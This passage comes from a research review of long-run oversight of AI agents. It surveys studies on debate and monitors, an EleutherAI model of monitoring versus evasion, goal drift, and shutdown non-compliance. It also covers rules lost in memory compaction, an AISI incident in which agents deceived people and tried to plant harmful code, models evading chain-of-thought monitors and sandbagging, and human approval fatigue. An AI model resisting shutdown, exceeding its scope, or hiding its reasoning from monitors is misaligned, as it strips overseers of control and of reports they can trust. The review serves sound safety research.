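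Debate is still the most common subject, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is favourable to it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a more cooperative alternative, with judges such as GPT-4o-mini and more capable consultants such as Claude Sonnet 4. The alternative gave more accurate results than debate in 10 of 12 conditions, so the format of oversight matters as well as the overseer's ability.

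The most worrying result for the nested scheme comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other before judges who were either people without expertise in the subject or less capable models, from small open ones up to GPT-5.2. Debate helped the people correct their judgements but did not help the models. This matters because the nested scheme relies on a weaker model to judge a stronger one at almost every step.

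A more capable monitor may not be a better one either. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors on mismatches that a 20-line program could detect. The models did little better than chance, and the shortfall had no detectable relation to their capability, though nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. When the researchers told the models what to compare, accuracy rose to almost 100%. The company could therefore easily lower some hazards by giving its monitor more precise instructions, but only for problems somebody has already thought of.

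There is little evidence on how well human oversight works in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and its authors know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

### A race between monitoring and evasion

The hazard can also rise because overseers use AI systems to build their monitoring tools. If those systems stop cooperating, the tools get worse, and the lack of cooperation becomes harder to detect. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has modelled this feedback mathematically, though for the AI labour that produces future AI systems across the industry rather than for a single deployment.

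The main variable is *q*, the share of this labour that is uncooperative, meaning that it makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to produce more labour like itself. Time runs on a clock that advances by one unit whenever the total amount of AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. The share changes according to

*q*′ = *γ*(*F*ᵤ/*F* − *q*), where *F*ᵤ = (1 − *O*)(*L* + *kq*)

*F* is the total production of new AI labour and *F*ᵤ is the uncooperative part, so *q* moves towards the uncooperative share of new production at a speed set by *γ*. *L* is leakage, the uncooperative labour that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident. *k* is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and *O* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed.

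*O* equals *f*/(*d* + *f* + *v*), where *d* stands for documented problems, *f* for fixed problems and *v* for ways of escaping notice, all relative to the amount of AI labour:

*d*′ = *M* − *ρd* − *d*

*f*′ = *ρd* − *f*

*v*′ = *V* − *v*

*M* is new monitoring by people and cooperative AI systems, and *ρ* is the rate at which developers fix known problems. *V* has two sources. Automation makes systems harder to follow even if nobody intends it, and uncooperative AI systems deliberately work on evasion. The last term in each equation represents dilution. As AI labour grows, old monitoring covers less of the total, and human labour, which stays constant, makes up a smaller share of it.

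With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and eventually settles at about 25%. At that level, uncooperative labour would reproduce 25 units out of every 100, and leakage would add almost 5 more. Fixes intercept about 19% of these uncooperative units, which leaves 24. Some of the intercepted work is lost, so total production is 96 units and the uncooperative share stays at 25% (24 out of 96).

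EleutherAI calls a stable share between 0 and 1 "endemic". The other stable outcome is complete dominance, in which no cooperative labour remains to build monitors. The share can't settle at zero as long as there is leakage. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats any share above 10% as high risk. On the central path, the share passes 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour.

Any one of these changes would keep the share below 10%:

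- leakage at about half the central estimate
- uncooperative labour that reproduces about 30% less effectively than cooperative labour
- about three times as much monitoring
- a rate of fixing known problems about six times as high

Fixing known problems faster has limited value on its own, because developers can fix only what they have found. Even an extremely high rate of fixing leaves the share at about 8%.

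The share *q* measures how much AI work is uncooperative, not the hazard of permanent loss of control. But if *q* stayed fixed above zero, and uncooperative work always carried some minimum risk of that loss, the hazards would sum to infinity. A stable share of 5% would then delay the loss but not prevent it.

EleutherAI also asked whether observers could tell early on if the uncooperative share would stay low, as it did in 35% of the simulated futures. The chance of this rose to 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI labour equalled human labour, and fell to 29% if it was higher. But for every future in which the share stayed low, there was another in which it didn't, and observed misbehaviour in the two never differed by more than two percentage points.

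The inputs are rough. EleutherAI gets its starting uncooperative share of 5% from an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5%, assuming that monitoring catches half. It also assumes that uncooperative AI labour is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, but admits that it has no strong reason to choose a factor of 2 over a factor of 10. Finally, it treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%.

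The model also holds leakage, reproduction and the rate of fixing constant, and it assumes that nobody changes policy in response to bad news. It leaves out direct attacks by uncooperative systems on cooperative ones, and corrections mistakenly applied to cooperative work. EleutherAI considers the model valid only while there is much more cooperative labour than uncooperative labour, so the central estimate of 25% is a better guide to the direction of the risk than to the final share.

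Its assumption that both kinds of labour reproduce equally well rests partly on an idea from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), that people can copy any strategy an unaligned AI system might use to gain long-term influence. Wei Dai objects in a comment on that post that people may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. If so, uncooperative labour would come to reproduce better than cooperative labour as AI systems became more capable, and its share would either settle at a higher level or grow until it dominated.

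## Experiments on whether agents stay within instructions over long runs

Estimating long-run risk requires measuring how often agents break their instructions and whether they do so more as they go on. Researchers have tested this by giving agents long tasks and then pressing them to change goals, ordering them to stop or compressing their memory. These tests last hours or, at most, a few days, and several measure length in steps or messages instead of time. None covers years of deployment in which the model, the engineers and the company's systems all change.

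### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm, where an agent managed a portfolio to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails from staff and stakeholders that favoured the other goal, though none ordered it to change. The drift score was how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal than it did in a run without this pressure. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

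All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions also told the agent to ignore the other goal. With these instructions, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal in the next ten steps. The software company could face the same problem if the vendor replaced the maintenance agent's model and the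 new model read the old one's notes.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether an agent would accept a new goal. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting. Resistance to drift is therefore not enough for oversight, because an agent that resists drift may also keep its old goal after the overseer changes it. Each experiment had ten runs, and the effect of an inherited history was quite different in a second simulation, set in an emergency room.

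### Orders to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey shutdown orders. It replayed recorded programming sessions, inserted an order to stop and recorded what the model did next. The 63,000 tests combined seven models, 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six kinds of order and ten positions in each session. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its operator.

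Models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests. The rate was 1.4% for SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions, and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified. Failure rates were mostly much higher in an earlier round without signatures. Biyani and colleagues also planted unauthorised shutdown orders in data that the agents read. The agents were supposed to ignore these orders and keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

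| Model | Failed to obey a signed order | Failed to obey an unsigned order | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

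When commands were not signed, the models that obeyed their operator most reliably were also the easiest for someone else to stop. A company that runs an agent for years therefore needs to keep both its signing keys and its stop command working.

Signatures did not prevent every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. In the other two collections, most models that failed to comply simply issued their next command, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

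Failure rates showed no consistent trend over a session. They rose from 0.3% to 1.2% on SWE-bench Verified, peaked at 4.5% near the middle on Terminal-Bench 2 before falling to 1.9%, and stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% in the developers' sessions. These figures track failures by progress through a conversation, so they don't show what an agent would do after six months.

The tests also gave the models no chance to stop an order from reaching them. Biyani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If the company can cut off the agent's access from outside, it can still intervene when the agent refuses an order. The failure rates then indicate how often it would have to do so.

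### Rules lost from memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history gets too long, the software running it usually has the model summarize the history, then replaces the history with the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule that appears nowhere else, the agent loses that rule.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked three rules against cheating in a task where agents had six hours to rebuild a program. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software's prompt included an instruction to keep the user's constraints. Part of this rise may reflect which models reached the later summaries, since some produced summaries far more often than others. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51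 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found a similar decline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model kept 53% of safety rules after one compaction and 10% after five, even when instructed to preserve them.

Some of Salle and colleagues' agents compacted their memory at a rate of at least 15 times per ten hours, which would amount to at least 13,000 times in a year of continuous work. The company might not notice rules lost in compaction, because the work can stay just as good. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction made little difference to task scores. In 44 real developer sessions, summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but those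 files may not mention an order to stay out of the payment system.

Salle and colleagues could not show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this more directly by giving agents a rule, compacting their history and then asking for something the rule forbade. Across seven models, the violation rate rose from 0% with the full history to 30% after one compaction. In a five-model comparison, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with a violation rate of 0% when the summary kept the restrictions and 87% when it omitted them.

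In Chen's experiment, violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. Chen eliminated the violations by putting the rule back into the agent's memory after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. The company could easily do this for its written policies. It would be harder for an instruction that an engineer gave in passing, because someone or something would first have to recognise it as a rule worth keeping.

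Rules can also weaken when one agent passes work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,296 simulated office tasks in which one agent correctly identified a restriction, such as a missing approval, and another acted on a written handoff. When the handoff stated the restriction in full, the second agent always respected it. After repeated compression, 97.2% of handoffs no longer treated the restriction as binding, and the second agent took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. One handoff still mentioned a missing security approval but called it a formality, so a search for the word "approval" would not have revealed the problem.

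### The 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw agents exceed their instructions on the real internet during a test of hacking skills in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations. Some agents tried to deceive people, and the most serious sequence of actions was an attempt to get harmful code into public software. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

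Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, turned off the developers' filters against misuse and given no specific instruction to stay off the wider internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the task appear impossible within the rules, but agents exceeded their scope in some correctly configured runs too. The figures therefore show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

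AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, so it could still stop the agents. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and general security monitoring eventually detected the behaviour. One agent had also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so ending a run did not end all of its effects.

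### What an agent's reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the maintenance agent wrote that it would skip a failing test to meet a deadline, a monitoring program could alert an engineer before the release. Monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning.

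Earlier in 2026, OpenAI thought models' control over their written reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring, but by September it was more worried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

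These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what it can hide than of what it hides without being told to. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the monitors that raised those flags relied on Astra's reasoning, some of the decrease could come from misbehaviour they missed.

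Future models may show less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which can do more computation internally by passing information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

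AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether hidden reasoning would replace written reasoning. They also disagreed about whether developers could prevent harm by monitoring an agent's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. If this worked, being unable to read the agent's reasoning would matter less. The experts were also divided on whether tests designed to tempt models into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence, and whether training a model to be honest or transparent would still work in deployment.

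AISI concludes that current methods largely work for today's systems, but that the properties they depend on are likely to weaken before newer methods are ready. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen and warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely measure these properties. The software company's monitor might suddenly stop being useful if the company's vendor switched to a less readable model, even if the monitor itself still ran perfectly.

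### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research finding that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how safe it is.

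In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continued, models more often mentioned that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that these mentions increased greatly even when the training was aimed only at capability. More recently, the AI publication Transformer reported that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra is aligned.

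This also makes one of OpenAI's most encouraging results harder to interpret. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra may be much better at respecting limits, better at recognising this kind of test, or both.

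The evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested sometimes made it more likely to misbehave. But another study of models with publicly available weights found that adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on their answers. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such statements can miss much of their awareness. A model that thinks it is being tested might also behave worse, because it believes the consequences aren't real. AISI does not know how far test awareness explains the behaviour of the agents in its 122 runs.

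Running more tests does not necessarily help if the agent can recognise them. Three thousand runs without a violation normally put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the violation rate. But if the agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 300 runs provide evidence about its behaviour when it thinks the work is real, and the upper bound on violations in that situation rises to about 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no upper bound for that situation.

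More realistic tests can be harder for models to recognise as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each session was to be a test. Sessions from real developers scored 0.43 on average, compared with more than 0.9 for the two benchmarks. Adding the shutdown exchange raised the developers' sessions to 0.79, close to the 0.81 the judges gave a separate set of real sessions. The tested models may have judged the sessions differently.

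The company could also send the maintenance agent unannounced stop orders during its normal work. This would test the agent in its real setting, but each drill would interrupt the service, so the company could not run thousands of them. If the agent obeyed all twelve monthly drills in a year, the company could be 95% confident only that the agent would disobey fewer than about 22% of such orders, assuming its behaviour had not changed during the year.

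## Studies of people who supervise automation

Carey and Everitt's proof that a correctable agent does no harm on average assumes an overseer who stays vigilant. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how people fail to do so. They describe four ways an overseer can become less effective even if the agent never changes: people lose attention during a long watch, miss rare faults more often than common ones, stop checking automation that usually works, and lose skills they no longer use.

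### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it moved twice as far. The longer they watched, the fewer of these jumps they noticed. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed.

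A reviewer may catch fewer faults because she has become worse at telling bad from good, or because she wants stronger evidence before she raises an alarm. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes how researchers have used signal detection theory since the early 1960s to separate these two causes.

Suppose an engineer at the software company stops 90% of the maintenance agent's harmful requests and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless ones. She then becomes more reluctant to refuse and wrongly stops only 1% of the harmless ones. If her suspicion ratings for the two kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, she now stops only about 59% of the harmful ones, even though she can tell the two kinds apart as well as before. At 200 requests a day, the change spares her colleagues about 18 mistaken refusals a day, so it may look like an improvement.

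*Beyond detection rate* points out that a detection rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The company would also need to track how often she refuses harmless requests. If those refusals fall along with her catches, she has probably become more reluctant to refuse.

Approving requests also differs from watching a dial because each request requires an answer. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, how soon and how far attention falls depends on the task's demands. Mackworth's result is therefore a good reason to expect some decline in attention among people who oversee agents, but it does not show how large that decline would be.

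### Rare faults

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the founding experiment on rare targets, run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the searches, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1% of them. Real targets are often even rarer, appearing in well below 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

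In *No stone unturned*, people who turned virtual cubes around to look for a letter T missed more targets when 10% of searches contained one than when 50% did. Giving up sooner doesn't seem to explain this, because they spent equally long on searches without a T at both rates. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two rates in 60 people and reached the conclusion in its title. If that is right, making the engineer spend longer on each request may not help much, because her mind can wander during the extra time too.

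### Trust in automation that usually works

In classic flight-simulator studies, professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automation had missed, or followed its false prompts without checking them. The error rate was around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the error, according to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece that reports the figure second-hand.

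*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in people who use coding agents. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks despite a hidden defect. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

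Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they often tested the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed the defect in two more tasks by other means.

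A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is only suggestive, because the second group had just six people and participants overall did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If it held up, it would be a problem for the software company, because a good maintenance agent might do hundreds of correct tasks between failures.

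### Skills that people stop using

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a problem that gets worse as automation improves. Operators are left to step in when the machine fails, which takes more skill than routine work, but the machine now does the routine work that maintained their skill. The paper argues for this effect without testing it experimentally, and direct measurements of it with AI systems are recent.

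The best-known study is of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, sometimes with AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI.

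The Polish study was not randomised, so something other than the software may explain its result. Doctors may have found less because they were busier. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. In a model that adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients, the odds were 0.93 times as high afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the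 software and returned to about their starting level without it.

The Norwegian trial is larger and followed each doctor for longer, so a big, unavoidable loss of skill is unlikely, but the trial's interval includes a modest one. In both countries, the doctors kept performing the procedure themselves while the software pointed things out. The company's engineers would lose much more practice because the maintenance agent writes the fixes for them.

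### Experiments with people who approve an agent's actions

A person answering an approval prompt judges an agent's next action, but the danger may come from something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know where the file came from.

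Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed four groups different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
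| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of arranging them better is uncertain, since the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Better information also takes longer to read. At these speeds, 200 requests a day would take the engineer 54 minutes with the shortest prompt and almost two hours with the best one. With the best prompt, she would wrongly refuse about 28 harmless requests a day.

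*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. A second group, which wrote standing rules in advance, blocked only about 40%. Each rule could allow a type of action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask. Of the group's 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask, and when it did, people approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far.

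Yan added some people to the second group without random assignment, so part of the gap may reflect who was in that group. The seven actions also varied in seriousness. In every group, most people who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and allowing that call hardly counts as a failure of oversight.

Clearer displays can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies. In the last, a new display helped 12 people find a web-browsing agent's errors faster but hardly changed their overall accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right if they had used the new display. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

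In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. Hossain and colleagues call the result mixed because overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

These experiments lack the two conditions that mattered most in older research, long sessions and rare faults. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes and Yan's about 11, too short for much fatigue. Faults were also common, appearing in half of the requests in the first experiment, 7 of 18 actions in the second, and four of the six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. If rarity affects approvals as it affects visual search, reviewers will catch a smaller share of faults in a real deployment. But people may take more care when the consequences are real. *Human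 oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems at work.

### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose the maintenance agent makes 200 approval requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The engineer will see a harmful request about once every five days, or 73 times a year. Suppose also that she catches 90% of them at first and 60% later, and that 1 in 100 of the harmful actions she misses would permanently disable the stop command.

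| | Catches 90% | Catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses per year | 7.3 | 29.2 |
| Chance of 30 days without a miss | 55% | 9% |
| Chance of losing the stop command within a year | 7% | 25% |

If her catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, the share she misses rises from 10% to 40%, which quadruples her misses. If the fall happens halfway through the year, she can expect about 18 misses that year.

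The company might not notice that the engineer was missing more harmful requests. The number the engineer stopped would fall from about 66 a year to about 44, but the same fall would occur if the agent had improved and was making fewer harmful requests. The company may not discover the missed requests for months.

### The argument that agents degrade their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems reinforce one another. In their account, agents produce plans, reasoning and requests faster than people can review them, so users start to approve them without much thought. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they need to review it properly.

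They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, training will favour whatever gets approved, including confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Tired users approve more of these, so training would favour them more strongly. In the earlier example, the engineer first approved 90% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones, a difference of 80 percentage points. After she became reluctant to refuse, she approved 99% and 41%, a difference of 58 points. An agent trained on her later approvals would have a weaker incentive to avoid harmful requests.

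The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from people using agents | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve without much thought | reports of approval fatigue; developers who take passing tests as proof that code is correct | decades of research on automation and trust |
| Users lose the skills they need | mostly developers' own accounts | Bainbridge's argument; studies of AI in medicine and writing |
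| Training rewards easy approval | none that measures the whole loop | chatbots that flatter users, who then prefer them |
| Agents learn what users will not check | agents that concealed failures in tests | none that shows agents adapting to a tired reviewer |

Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential", and it depends on what developers do with approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals in real use may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, which is a reason not to train on them as if they were considered judgements.

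The evidence about skills does not fully support the broader claim. People lose practice when they hand over the work. In the Norwegian trial, even a long period with AI assistance caused no measurable loss of skill. An engineer who reviewed the agent's changes and also wrote some of her own might keep her skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before they saw the results of their first three tasks, and 18 of 35 afterwards. They checked about as often, but were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it. Everyone received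 this feedback, so ordinary practice may explain part of the gain. An engineer in a real deployment would rarely get such prompt feedback on what she had missed.

### Remedies with measured effects

The company could provide that feedback by planting harmless test faults among the agent's requests. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added searches with known targets to a task where real targets were rare, and told people after each added search whether they had been right. This reduced misses. But when there were two kinds of target, people improved most on the kind that the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they had learned to look for that target's features rather than to inspect more items. Fake changes to the payment system might therefore help the engineer notice real ones, but do little to help her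 notice a job that the stop command can no longer reach.

Planted faults would also reveal a decline in the engineer's catch rate. With one planted a day, she should catch about 27 in a 30-day month if her rate is 90% and about 18 if it is 60%, a difference large enough to notice within a month or two. A decline would be harder to detect from real harmful requests, because only about six arrive each month and the company learns of the missed ones late, if at all.

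Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks and having people regularly work without AI, but they report no measurements of how much these steps help people who oversee agents. Breaks should help tired reviewers pay attention, though a rested engineer would still see a harmful request only once in five days. If AI caused the decline in doctors' detection rate in Poland, regular practice without it did not prevent that decline, since the doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived.

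Another remedy is to show people only the requests that matter. Yan tested this with a third group, for whom a language model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw all 18. The session was so short that the filter had little fatigue to relieve. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated longer sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Showing fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered, and the ranking of the policies it compared changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

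Suppose a filter sends the engineer only 20 of the maintenance agent's requests a day. Suppose also that it passes on 89.2% of the harmful ones, the share of violations that Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected in their benchmark by tracking where each file came from. About 1 in 110 of the requests she sees is then harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000. If the lighter load keeps her catch rate at 90%, about 14 harmful requests a year get through, half as many as when she reviews everything and catches 60%. But if she still catches only 60%, about 34 get through, because the filter fails to send her some harmful requests and she misses others that it does send.

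The company could instead let the monitor itself block actions. For one agent in Hossain and colleagues' tests, this cut the share of runs in which an unsafe action took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. A tired reviewer no longer makes those decisions, but the company then depends on the monitor having a complete record of events.

People and monitors can't stop an action that the rules allow without review. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports simulations in which an agent split a forbidden payment into small pieces. The agent always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one.

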